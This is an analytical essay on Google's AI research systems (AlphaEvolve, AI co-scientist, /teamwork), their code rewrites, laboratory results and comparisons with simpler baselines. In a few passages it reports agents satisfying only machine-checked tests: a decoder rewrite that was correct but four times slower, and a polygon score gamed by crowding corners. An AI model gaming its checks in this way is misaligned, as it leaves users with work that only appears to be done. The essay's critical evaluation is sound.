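libgav1 decodes AV1, a common format for online video. It is an ideal program to rewrite, because for a given video there is exactly one correct output. The agents' version has about 170,000 lines of Rust, and its first draft was the one that gave the right output at a quarter of the speed. If the original managed 60 frames per second on some computer, that draft would have managed 15, which is useless for watching a film.

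The agents' code passed their check, which compared only the pictures. With a speed target and profiling tools, which show where a program spends its time, the agents would have reached 72 to 78 frames per second in this example, about five times as many as before. They were evidently capable of writing fast code all along, but their checks did not require it.

Programmers rarely need to be told that a video decoder should be able to play video. A team of agents might not need to be told either, but over thousands of model calls, its work will tend to meet the requirements that a machine checks at the expense of those that everyone takes for granted. There are probably other unstated requirements for libgav1, such as limiting battery use on a phone. A faster program can use more power if it keeps more cores busy, so someone would have to measure power use too.

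Google's Kavukcuoglu also reported that agents had replaced 32,000 lines of assembly code in the libgav1 decoder with Rust, and that the result was 2.7 times as fast as an earlier Rust version written by people. This figure is much larger than the 20 to 30 percent gain mostly because it uses a different baseline. If both figures describe roughly the same program and the same tests, the human version ran at a little less than half the speed of the original.

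Ordinary use has tested a rewrite outside Google more severely than either of these. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code depends on Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Willison (2026) quotes the Bun developers' account of using parallel agents to rewrite it in Rust. They had a test suite with a million assertions that didn't depend on the programming language, and when something went wrong, they fixed the process that produced the code instead of editing the code by hand. Claude Code has used the new version since June 17. Three weeks later, the developers reported that it started 10 percent faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone had noticed the change. This is strong evidence that the rewrite works, because users of a popular tool try far more combinations than any test suite covers.

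The Bun rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, 180 times as much as Google's operating system. The comparison isn't quite fair because the models and prices differ, but it gives an idea of how much more it costs to build software that people rely on than to build a demonstration.

### How much of the work is the evaluator?

Critics of AlphaEvolve often argue that much of the achievement lies in designing the evaluator. In their view, the hard part is turning a vague goal into a score that can't be cheated, and the search that follows is routine.

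The online shop Coolblue wanted better forecasts of demand over 28 days, and designing the evaluator required knowledge of its business. Coolblue needs accurate forecasts for the first seven days as well as for the whole period, so the score combines the errors for both. The score also has a strict penalty for forecasts that are too low, because a shop that orders too little runs out of stock. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve reduced the forecasting error by over 5 percent in only 200 iterations.

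Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius make the evaluator sound like a formality by describing it as one of only two things a user has to provide. Dmitrii Batkovich, one of the users they quote, is more direct, saying that "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". His company, JetBrains, makes programming tools and reports speed gains of 15 to 20 percent. In this view, AlphaEvolve takes over the search but leaves the judgment to people. That fits most of what the critics say about who does what, but not their claim that the search is routine, since JetBrains had known that such optimizations were possible and found them too time-consuming to explore.

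Some of the other results support JetBrains. The advertising company WPP was already measuring how well its models predicted campaign success, and its researchers had gained only about 1 percent by hand. With AlphaEvolve they gained 5 to 10 percent. If a good metric were enough, WPP and FM Logistic would already have had these improvements. The critics are right about new problems, where nobody has a metric yet, but less convincing about old ones, where the metric has existed for years and people have run out of ideas or time. The testimonials don't show whether AlphaEvolve was necessary or whether a much simpler search with the same evaluator would have done as well.

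The criticism applies to /teamwork too, although a user can start without writing an evaluator. The agents that rewrote Zircon and libgav1 relied on existing tests that programmers had written over many years. If a company's old software has few tests, writing good ones may be most of the cost of moving it to Rust.

Developers of similar projects elsewhere have reached the same conclusion. An engineer at Anthropic, who had a team of agents write a C compiler, found the compiler less worth writing about than how to design tests that keep unsupervised agents on track. Kurtzer's *Ginux* describes a kernel that a single persistent agent task wrote in eleven days. The kernel can start much of the software of Rocky Linux 10, a widely used version of Linux. That is more than Google's operating system could do, but a person had set the architecture, milestones and acceptance criteria, and decided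 when to stop. Kurtzer attributes the result to this human expertise and to tests that the agent could run, but still calls Ginux a research prototype because no independent reviewer has audited its security.

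## Biology and chemistry: results checked in the laboratory

The best evidence for AI co-scientist is still three sets of laboratory experiments that Google first described in February 2025. They concern drugs for leukaemia, treatments for liver scarring, and the spread of DNA between bacteria. The liver and bacteria experiments have their own journal papers, in addition to the *Nature* paper on the system.

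### Existing drugs against leukaemia

Acute myeloid leukaemia is an aggressive blood cancer. Gottweis and colleagues used AI co-scientist to look for existing drugs that might work against it, because doctors already know their doses and side effects. Cancer specialists picked five drugs from the highest-ranked suggestions, and a laboratory tested them on leukaemia cells in dishes. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the cells' viability. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, halved viability in the most sensitive cells at a concentration of only 7 nanomolar.

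Three of the five drugs succeeded, but the specialists had already removed the weaker suggestions, so the result is less remarkable than it would be for drugs picked at random. Two of the successes, pacritinib and binimetinib, were hardly surprising because doctors had already tried both in people with this leukaemia. Pacritinib also blocks FLT3, a protein that mutations make overactive in about a third of patients. The experiment shows that AI co-scientist can suggest sensible drugs, but not that specialists would have missed them without it.

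Gottweis and colleagues addressed this in a second round by looking for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Of the three they tested, only KIRA6 worked. This is the compound that did well in one cell line but poorly in the line named in its hypothesis. KIRA6 is a research compound that no regulator has approved, so nobody knows a safe dose for patients, which removes the main advantage of starting from existing drugs.

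Even the good result with KIRA6 doesn't confirm AI co-scientist's reason for proposing it. The system proposed the compound because it blocks the protein IRE1α, but Mahameed and colleagues had found in 2019 that it also strongly blocks KIT, a protein that helps some leukaemia cells grow. The cells may have died for either reason. Researchers could test the IRE1α explanation by removing the gene for that protein from the cells. If KIRA6 harmed the altered cells just as much, the explanation would be wrong, though the compound might still be useful.

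### Liver scarring in organoids

Repeated injury makes the liver form scar tissue, a process called fibrosis that can end in liver failure. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford asked AI co-scientist how epigenetic changes, which turn genes on or off without altering the DNA sequence, contribute to fibrosis. The system proposed three drug targets: a family of enzymes called HDACs, the enzyme DNMT1 and the protein BRD4.

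The group tested drugs against each of the three targets in organoids, tiny clusters of human liver cells that reproduce some of the organ's structure. They added a signalling protein that causes scarring, then measured whether the drugs reduced the scarring without poisoning the cells. Drugs against two of the targets, HDACs and BRD4, did. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which doctors already use to treat a type of lymphoma. The group published the results in *Advanced Science* in 2025 as *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*.

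Peltz had also chosen two targets himself, and the drugs against those didn't help, whereas two of the AI's three drugs did. This is only weak evidence that the AI chose better. If two of five drugs work and which two is random, both will be among the AI's three 30 percent of the time.

The novelty of these targets is doubtful. In March 2025, Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* that Steven O'Reilly, of the biotech company Alcyomics, considered the drugs already known to be antifibrotic and saw nothing new in the result. The older literature supports O'Reilly. A 1999 study found that a drug against HDACs restrains the scar-forming cells of rat livers, and a 2015 paper is titled *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis*. Google nevertheless called the targets new in its first paper on the system. The title of the journal version refers to re-purposing, a more modest claim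 that is easier to defend. The tests in human organoids do add evidence, since a drug that works in rat cells often fails in human ones.

### How bacteria share islands of DNA

The third experiment, with José Penadés, concerns phage-inducible chromosomal islands, stretches of DNA in a bacterium's chromosome that use viruses to travel to other bacteria. These viruses, called phages, have a shell that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A given tail usually fits only certain bacteria. Some islands carry the genes for their own shells but not for tails, yet researchers had found nearly identical islands of this kind in different species.

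Penadés's team had discovered that the islands leave the cell in shells without tails and then pick up tails from phages around them. If the tail comes from a phage that infects a different species, the island can enter that species. The team had shown in the laboratory that these mixed particles deliver their DNA. The experiments appeared in *Cell* in 2025 as *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, and a companion paper in the same journal describes the test of AI co-scientist.

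When the system ranked the same explanation first, Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer. Google said it didn't. But part of the answer was already in a 2023 paper by his team, which reported that these islands steal the tails of phages. According to Le Page, the researchers had given the system this paper. At the time, the team thought that an island could take tails only from phages in the same cell, so the paper lacked the idea that it could also find them outside.

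Penadés replied that all the pieces were already in print but scattered, and that the system had put them together. Le Page adds that it may have found the answer because it overlooked the assumption that had held the researchers back. Both explanations can be true, and combining scattered findings is useful. But the system also had an easier task than the team did years earlier, because someone who knew the answer had written the question and selected the background reading. Those choices can point towards the answer even if nobody intends them to.

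This hypothesis was correct, but people had already tested it, so AI co-scientist added nothing new to biology by proposing it. Penadés told the BBC that one of the other four explanations, lower on the list, had never occurred to his team and that they had started working on it. At that point, no experiment supported it.

In the leukaemia and liver experiments, the suggestions with the best laboratory results mostly had earlier evidence behind them, while KIRA6, the newer idea, had mixed results. This is expected from a system that relies heavily on the literature, because an idea that several papers already support is more likely to be right. A high success rate in the laboratory is therefore a poor measure of originality.

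By June 2026, Google had been testing AI co-scientist with scientists around the world, and it presented four collaborations that it had selected in an article. Measuring how often the system's suggestions are confirmed by experiment would require testing a fixed number of its top-ranked hypotheses and publishing every result, including the failures.

### The chemistry in the /teamwork announcement

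The chemistry in Google Research's November post is most likely the nuclear magnetic resonance work that 郑 describes. That work is about identifying molecules, not designing or making them.

A nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum shows how the nuclei in a molecule respond to radio waves in a strong magnetic field. The response depends on the neighbouring atoms, so the spectrum contains clues to the molecule's structure. For example, ethanol and dimethyl ether both consist of two carbons, six hydrogens and one oxygen. The hydrogens in ethanol are in three different positions and give three groups of signals, with sizes in the ratio 3:2:1, while the six in dimethyl ether are equivalent and give a single signal. A chemist who sees three groups can therefore rule out dimethyl ether.

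郑 reports that the 30 agents worked with a simulator constrained by physics. Such a simulator can calculate the spectrum that a proposed structure should have, and if this doesn't match the measured spectrum, the structure is probably wrong. The problem suits /teamwork unusually well because the laboratory has already measured the spectrum, so the agents can test thousands of structures against it without returning to the laboratory.

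The reported accuracy of 95 percent is hard to judge because 郑's summary doesn't name the test set, and test sets for this task vary widely in difficulty. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* describes a single agent that works through a spectrum in the steps a chemist would take, using processing tools and tables of typical signals. Its first answer was right for 71 percent of the molecules in one dataset, compared with 66 percent for graduate students. It scored 80 percent on a second dataset and 19 percent on a third. A score of 95 percent from a team of 30 agents would be a clear improvement on the first dataset and an astonishing one on the third. The result would be less impressive if the spectra were simulated, because simulated spectra lack the impurities and overlapping signals that make real ones difficult.

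Two molecules that are mirror images have identical spectra in ordinary solvents, so a perfect match cannot show which one is present. Chemists need a different measurement to tell them apart, which matters because one may be a medicine and the other useless or harmful.

Google has since released a tool for tandem mass spectrometry, another common way to identify molecules. The method weighs a molecule, breaks it apart and weighs the fragments. *Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity* (Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which combines Gemini with established software. Skills are packages of instructions and tools that an agent can use for one kind of work. An Antigravity user can therefore do chemistry with an ordinary agent and the right skills, without starting a /teamwork project.

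### Designing molecules in Antigravity

Google's studies of drug-like molecules and antimicrobial peptides, published in the autumn, used Antigravity's science tools in this way. Google presented neither as a /teamwork run.

*Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from two lung cancer drugs that block the same protein, ALK. Crizotinib, the older drug, has five main bonds around which its parts can rotate, so in solution it twists into many shapes. It has to settle into one of them to bind to the protein, and this loss of freedom weakens the binding. Chemists can avoid some of this weakening by adding a bond that closes the molecule into a large ring, or macrocycle, which holds it in the right shape before it binds. Lorlatinib, the newer drug, is such a ring and has effectively no rotating bonds. *Google, Antigravity용 Cheminformatics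 Skills 출시* (박, 2026) explains this chemistry in detail, in Korean.

The agent's task was to propose more rings of this kind. It first collected thousands of related compounds from papers and patents within minutes and removed irrelevant ones, such as solvents. A report from the demonstration covers 568 compounds. The agent then compared pairs of molecules that differ in one place, trained models to predict potency, designed new macrocycles and suggested ways to make them. The whole process took about an hour, while chemists usually need several days for one such round. Gemini planned the steps, and RDKit, an open-source chemistry program, did the calculations on the molecules. Using RDKit for the calculations makes sense because it doesn't misplace atoms, and a single misplaced atom turns a molecule into a different one.

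The weak point was the prediction of potency. 박 lists four scores from the demonstration's screens, 0.38, 0.26, 0.20 and −0.16, for models tested on 15 to 17 compounds that had been absent from their training data. These are values of

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always guesses the average potency. The typical error is proportional to √(1 − R²), so at 0.38 it is about 21 percent smaller than the error from guessing the average, and at −0.16 it is about 8 percent larger. With so few test compounds, the differences between the four scores may be due to chance.

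The models' predictions are also less reliable for new macrocycles than for compounds that resemble the training data, so they give a chemist little reason to prefer one of the agent's designs over another. Google presents the designs as hypotheses to test in experiments, and no one had made any of the compounds by the end of the demonstration.

The peptide study came a little closer to laboratory testing. Antimicrobial peptides are short chains of amino acids that kill bacteria, often by damaging the cell membrane. In *Google Antigravity: Accelerating Antimicrobial Peptide Search*, Tian, Bileschi and colleagues (2026) present Antigravity as a workbench for finding new ones. According to IT之家 (2026), in *谷歌Antigravity平台加速抗菌肽新药研发*, the researcher sets the biological goal and strategy, and agents search the databases, analyse structures and review the literature. ProtNLM, a Google model that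 predicts a protein's function from its sequence, helps the agents search millions of proteins with unknown functions. The researcher can also examine a predicted structure with the agent in a 3D viewer, and can mark a region to ask about it.

The search produced one candidate peptide, predicted to be active against bacteria that infect the airways. In mid-October it was being tested in the laboratory. A positive result would be the first evidence that the search works, but one peptide couldn't show how often it works.

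*Computational exploration of global venoms for antimicrobial discovery with Venomics artificial intelligence*, a study that did not use Antigravity, reports a fuller test. Its researchers used a deep-learning model to search 40,626,260 peptides in animal venom proteins and found 386 candidates unlike known antimicrobial peptides. They tested 58, and 53 were active. This high success rate shows that computer predictions can be very good when there is plenty of data on similar molecules.

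A laboratory can test only a small fraction of the peptides a computer can examine. The 58 peptides tested were about one in 700,000 of those the computer examined. Making a single peptide often costs $200 to $500, so making every peptide the computer examined would have cost at least $8 billion. Peptides that work in a dish may still fail as drugs, because many antimicrobial peptides break down in the blood or harm human cells. Penn Engineering's *Penn Engineers Create AI Tool to Speed Antibiotic Discovery* notes that the peptides in a similar project would still need work on safety, stability and how long they last in the body.

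### What a simulation can rule out

Software can reject many candidates that are bad or unlikely to work before anyone makes them. A program can easily spot a carbon atom with five ordinary bonds, a molecule that somebody has already patented, or a compound too large for the protein pocket where it is supposed to bind. It can also compare a proposed structure with a spectrum. But a molecule that passes all these checks may still do nothing in a cell.

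Predicting whether a molecule will bind is much harder. Docking programs try to do this by fitting a model of the molecule into a model of the protein and scoring the fit. Mahale (2026), in *This Week In Cheminformatics*, summarizes a benchmark by Gutermuth and colleagues that tested three docking programs on pairs of molecules. Both molecules in each pair had gone through the same laboratory test, and one was at least ten times as potent as the other. None of the programs picked the more potent molecule significantly better than a rule based only on molecular weight.

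A docking score would be a risky evaluator for an evolutionary search. Larger molecules touch the protein in more places and tend to score better, so a search could improve its score by making molecules bigger, just as AlphaEvolve once improved a polygon's score by crowding its corners together. Mathematicians could see that mistake by looking at the polygon, but a mistake in a molecule may appear only after a chemist has spent weeks making it.

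Newer models do better, though partly because they have memorized past measurements. In the same benchmark, Boltz-2 beat the docking programs, but an even simpler method beat Boltz-2 by looking up the most similar molecule in the same database of past measurements and using its potency as the prediction. Boltz-2 may therefore be most useful for proteins that chemists have already studied thoroughly. Aspuru-Guzik's *Computational outputs for: Discovery of Nanomolar CDK2 Inhibitors Using Boltz-2* documents one such case. The project used Boltz-2 to score 10,000 virtual compounds, and chemists made 57 compounds. The project found potent inhibitors of CDK2, a protein involved in cell division, but the database already contained more than 10,000 inhibitors of CDK2 and its relatives.

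Suppose that ten of 10,000 candidates work, and a simulation passes nine of them while rejecting 99 percent of the rest. About 109 candidates pass, which cuts the number the laboratory has to test by a factor of almost 100 and may decide whether the project is possible at all. But only nine of those 109 work, and nobody can tell which without testing them.

A laboratory that can test even a few candidates per problem can tolerate a fairly high failure rate. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets. Only 22 to 35 percent of the designs bound, but at least one worked for 14 of the targets. If each design independently has a 25 percent chance of binding, ten designs give a 94 percent chance of at least one success. No computer score could have replaced these laboratory results, since Claude had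 presumably considered all its designs worth testing.

### Faster laboratories

If an AlphaEvolve search had to test 2,000 candidates in the laboratory, ten at a time for a week each, it would take nearly four years. AI co-scientist avoids this delay by running its tournament before any experiments. /teamwork could wait for results because its teams keep their state in files, but a team that works for hours or days would spend most of a laboratory project waiting.

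Laboratory robots can shorten the wait for experimental results. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes agents connected to such robots, so that each round's results guide the design of the next. The agents found proteins that bind strongly to cancer targets, at concentrations below 10 nanomolar. This process resembles AlphaEvolve's loop, with a robot in place of the evaluator.

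Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that, in a collaboration with Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 and the company's own system, Maria, devised a new chemical reaction and confirmed it in the laboratory in 31 days. The reaction joins two common kinds of building block, amines and aldehydes, through a nitrogen atom and then removes the nitrogen, leaving the two pieces connected by carbon. Both steps happen in one vessel, so chemists don't have to purify the product in between. Maria's robotic laboratory works with millionths of a litre, so it can run many experiments at once and uses little material on those that fail.

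The two projects are the best indication of how AlphaEvolve, AI co-scientist and /teamwork might eventually check their own ideas in chemistry, although none of these systems produced either project. Checking ideas in biology will probably be slower. A robot can fill hundreds of dishes in an hour, but many human cells take about a day to divide, and a test of whether a drug prevents scarring has to last long enough for scars to form.

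## Controlled comparisons with simpler methods

When AlphaEvolve or a /teamwork team solves a hard problem, the success may come from the language model, the amount of computing, or the way the system organizes the search. A record-setting result alone doesn't show how much each contributed, because asking the same model the same question 10,000 times and keeping the best answer might have produced it too.

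Researchers use two kinds of experiment to test whether a system's complexity improves its results. An ablation removes one part of the system and reruns the rest, so that any drop in performance shows what the part contributed. An equal-budget comparison gives a simpler method the same number of dollars, tokens or hours as the full system. For example, if a single agent solves a problem in 20 percent of its attempts, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 89 percent of the time. A team of ten agents has to exceed that rate to show that its organization helps.

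### AlphaEvolve with parts removed

Novikov and colleagues tested reduced versions of AlphaEvolve on two tasks, finding matrix multiplication methods and kissing numbers. On both tasks, one version replaced evolution with giving the model the same seed program every time, and another left background material out of the prompt. On matrix multiplication, they also tested three more versions, one that used only a small model, one that didn't evolve the instructions, and one that could change only a single function. The full system beat every reduced version. They ran each version three times with different random seeds and compared results at the same share of the computing budget.

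AlphaEvolve's ablations are decent evidence that its components help on the two tasks tested, but AlphaEvolve had already set records on both. The version without evolution is also a weak baseline, because the model never sees its earlier attempts, and showing it a few would take little extra programming.

*DeltaEvolve* (2026) tests what the model learns from earlier programs in an AlphaEvolve-style loop. Removing the scores from the prompt made little difference. Performance collapsed when the earlier programs were chosen at random instead of by score, even though the model could still see their scores. The model apparently learns more from the code of good programs than from their scores.

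*CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system, also found that the design of the search matters. One test was to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With 26 circles, a basic form of evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. With 32, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. These comparisons used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, which may need more help from the search than Gemini does.

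### Evolution against repeated sampling

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) is the most thorough independent test. It compares evolutionary systems with two very simple methods. In the first, the model is asked for a program many times, all the programs are run, and the best is kept. The second works in rounds. In each round, the model is given a random selection of the programs from the last round that ran without crashing, and is asked for new ones. Neither method favours high-scoring programs when selecting what to include in the next prompt.

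AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from the company Sakana AI. (Risi works there and Gideoni was an intern, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.) Each method got $20 per problem, Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts for nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. These are five of the nine:

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sampling in rounds |
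|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Spheres in eleven dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sampling in rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and plain repeated sampling did so on four. Sampling in rounds also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result on four.

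The AlphaEvolve column comes from the original paper, and AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice. The result in the last row could therefore mean either that $20 is far too little for this problem or that AlphaEvolve searches better. ShinkaEvolve also ran only once per problem, so luck may have decided some of the close results.

How people stated the problem mattered more than which method they used. On the uncertainty inequality, every method lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which reached its best published circle packing in all three runs with the advice but in only one of three with a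 minimal prompt.

Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems, with 50 programs per method. Sampling in rounds beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit each. Plain repeated sampling matched AIDE in only two, so seeing earlier attempts helped in these competitions.

These results are hard to reconcile with *DeltaEvolve*, because sampling in rounds also picks earlier programs at random. Different tasks and budgets may explain the discrepancy. With a small budget, a strong model may find most of what it can within a few rounds, before careful selection helps. But Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold for much larger budgets.

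*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, the paper on AlphaProof Nexus, includes Google DeepMind's own cost comparison. The basic version of the system runs separate agents. The full version adds a shared database of their attempts, as in AlphaEvolve, and a tournament in which a cheaper model ranks the attempts and gives them Elo ratings, as in AI co-scientist. It can also call AlphaProof. The system uses ratings because Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, which gives an evolutionary search no way to tell which failed attempts are more promising.

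The basic version solved all nine Erdős problems that the full version had solved. In the researchers' main cost comparison, which covers six of these problems, the full version cost between a fifth and half as much as the basic one on the two where it did best, and roughly twice as much on the other four. The test favours the full version because it leaves out any problem that only the basic version can solve. Basic agents running on smaller Gemini models solved none of the problems, so the model mattered more than how the agents were organized. The researchers had chosen the full version because simple agents did poorly on competition problems at the time, and they expect its advantage to shrink as models improve.

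These costs include only successful searches. *h1* (2026), a paper on another prover, uses the same measure and notes this limitation. If a search costs $200 and fails half the time, the reported cost is $200, but each proof costs $400 on average.

*CVEvolve* (2026) reports a comparison that is closer to the difference between AlphaEvolve and /teamwork. Its agent can look at the data, write its own evaluation code and revise its program several times before it submits a candidate. On a scientific data-processing task, the agent's error on new data was 0.12, compared with 0.23 for OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve that had stopped improving by the end of its 500 rounds. Giving the agent more freedom within each round seems to have helped, although its developers ran the test and the budgets weren't equal.

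### Does a higher Elo rating mean a better idea?

The main question for AI co-scientist is whether its tournament picks out better answers. Higher-rated answers were more often correct on the "diamond" set of GPQA, 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Gottweis and colleagues found that the top-rated answer to each question was correct 78.4 percent of the time. This figure would be more informative alongside the result of a majority vote, which asks the model each question several times and takes the most common answer. When Gideoni and colleagues used automated search to design ways of answering competition mathematics questions, the designs it first picked all did worse than a majority vote. The search had tested each design on so few questions that it often picked one that had scored well by luck.

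Seven biomedical experts supplied 15 open research goals, along with their own best guesses at solutions. Co-scientist's ideas for these goals received higher Elo ratings than other models' ideas. But the ratings came from co-scientist's own tournament, so this result mostly shows that the system gives higher ratings to the kind of ideas it was built to produce.

Experts also judged the output for 11 of the goals. On scales from 1 to 5, they gave co-scientist an average of 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Its average rank among the systems was 2.36, where 1 is best. These scores are respectable, but with only 11 goals they are imprecise. If single ratings vary by about one point, each average rating has a margin of error of about 0.6 in either direction. The experts also judged the ideas before any experiment had tested them.

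### TCSBench

Google's main benchmark result for /teamwork is on TCSBench. In August, Google reported a score of 71 percent for Teamwork with Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 67.7 percent with the preceding Flash model. Both scores are for teams, so the comparison is between two models and can't show whether a team does better than a single agent. The difference is also only ten of the 300 problems, which could easily be luck.

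*TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark on which Lin and colleagues tested different critics. Its 300 tasks come from papers at the three leading theoretical computer science conferences between 2020 and 2026. The model gets the definitions and earlier results it needs, in at most 10,000 tokens, and has to prove a given statement without internet access. Leaving out some of the earlier results makes a task harder, because the model then has to prove those as well. The model is not shown the published proof, although it may have been trained on it.

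Most of the people who built TCSBench work at Google, and some of them also built the system behind Long Proof. The grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash, is also a Google model. It judges each proof four times, and a proof needs at least three favourable verdicts to pass. The grader can rank systems that are far apart, but up to one in ten of its decisions may be wrong, so it can't reliably separate 71 percent from the 68 percent that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro scored without a team.

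The same paper contains a more useful comparison than the one Google announced. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3 percent of the statements when it answered directly and 54 percent inside Colosseum, the system that became Long Proof. But Colosseum used far more computing. In the configuration described earlier, it writes 62 strategy cards and has a falsifier attack each of them, which takes more than 100 model calls before work on the proof begins. Gemini 3.1 Deep Think, which simply reasons for longer, reached 52 percent. Most of the gain may therefore come from using more computing on each problem.

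The 71 percent comes from using critiques to choose between two teams' proofs. Colosseum solved 162 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 165 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. In 107 cases exactly one of the two proofs was right, and using the critiques led to the right choice in 103 of them. The method therefore worked well, but for choosing between proofs from two different models. Paparas and colleagues argue that a model judges its own proofs poorly. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, its verdicts were unanimous 93.4 percent of the time, so the votes were little help in identifying doubtful proofs.

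### Working in parallel or in turn

Google's finding behind /boost is that successive steps beat parallel agents on tightly connected code. According to Cornelißen, this finding comes from an analysis of past runs. That is weaker evidence than an experiment because, if engineers gave the hardest jobs to the largest teams, the teams would look worse than they are. /boost itself also does some work in parallel. Google's *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)* lists "Parallel execution & verification" as the second of its three phases.

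*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., December 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, keeping the tools and token budgets the same. On financial analysis, where agents can research different parts of a question separately, a team with a coordinator did about 81 percent better than one agent. On planning tasks set in *Minecraft*, where each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. A team has to spend part of its budget on messages, which help little on such tasks.

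The study also found that teams rarely helped once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. That threshold came from year-old models and tasks much shorter than a /teamwork project, so it probably doesn't apply to /teamwork.

Newer work is more favourable to teams. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents with no assigned roles share notes in a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a team matched the success rate of four times as many agents working separately, and its advantage grew with its size. In another task, agents had to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with high accuracy. Four communicating agents wrote one of 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best single agent and 2,461 for the best known human solution.

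Park and colleagues add that separate agents may do better when the budget is small or when there is no clear measure of progress. In the digit task, every agent can see at once that a smaller file is better and copy the idea behind it. A Rewrite team can similarly count the tests that pass. Long Proof has no measure as clear, because an argument that looks nearly finished may contain a gap that nobody can close. Its teams have to rely on critics to decide which ideas are worth sharing.

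How well a team coordinates also affects its cost. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Wilson Lin, 2026), from the coding company Cursor, compared an older and a newer design for large teams that build the database program SQLite from scratch. The newer design coordinated better and reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Cursor was testing its own product, and it compared two team designs rather than a team with a simpler method. The result still suggests that a finding about teams in general may not hold for a particular team.

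### The missing test

There appears to be no published test that compares /teamwork with AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist, or with a single agent, on the same problems at equal cost.

The second comparison would be fairly easy for Google to run on TCSBench. One group of runs would use the Long Proof pattern with a single model. In a second group, the same model would write separate proofs of each statement until it had spent as much money, and the same critics would choose which proof to submit. If every attempt had an independent 30.3 percent chance of success, three attempts would contain a correct proof 66 percent of the time. Real attempts will do worse because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, and the test would measure how much worse. In a third group, one agent would spend the whole budget revising a single proof, to show whether successive work is better still.

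Comparing all three systems is harder because they take different inputs. Each problem would need both a score, such as the length of a delivery route, and a description in ordinary language. AI co-scientist would need an agent to turn its ideas into code, and that agent's usage would count towards the budget. The researchers should run the comparison twice, because /teamwork could lose when an evaluator is provided but win when it isn't. In the first round, every system would get the same evaluator, which would isolate the quality of the search. In the second, each would get only the description, and the time people spent writing an evaluator for AlphaEvolve would count against it.

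Outsiders should choose the problems before any system has tried them, and keep a separate evaluator hidden for the final scoring. All systems should use the same model and background material, since a few expert hints can change the outcome. The costs have to include failed runs and every call to a critic or ranking model. The test also needs about 350 runs per method, or somewhat fewer if every method attempts the same problems, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 70 percent.

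## Who can use each system, and at what cost

Until 2026, hardly anyone outside Google could run such a test, because Google decided who could use AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist. It opened both in stages, most of them before the November announcement of /teamwork.

### From invitation to wider release

When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it planned early access only for selected academics. In December 2025, Google Cloud started a private preview for its customers. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) invited companies to contact their Google Cloud representative if they had an optimization problem they could define in code and measure objectively. AlphaEvolve became generally available on 9 July 2026, so any Google Cloud customer can now use it.

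At first, Google limited AI co-scientist to trusted testers. In May 2026, Kohli and Matias announced Hypothesis Generation, a tool built with AI co-scientist, on Google Labs, the company's site for experimental products. Scientists could register their interest, and Google began admitting them gradually. Some large organizations, including the drug maker Daiichi Sankyo and the US national laboratories, were already using AI co-scientist through a private preview on Google Cloud.

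In the same announcement, Google introduced a second Google Labs tool, Computational Discovery, which combines AlphaEvolve with another system, Empirical Research Assistance. The tool generates and scores thousands of versions of a program in parallel, for example to find a better model for forecasting solar power. Scientists could therefore apply for a tool based on AlphaEvolve about two months before AlphaEvolve itself became generally available.

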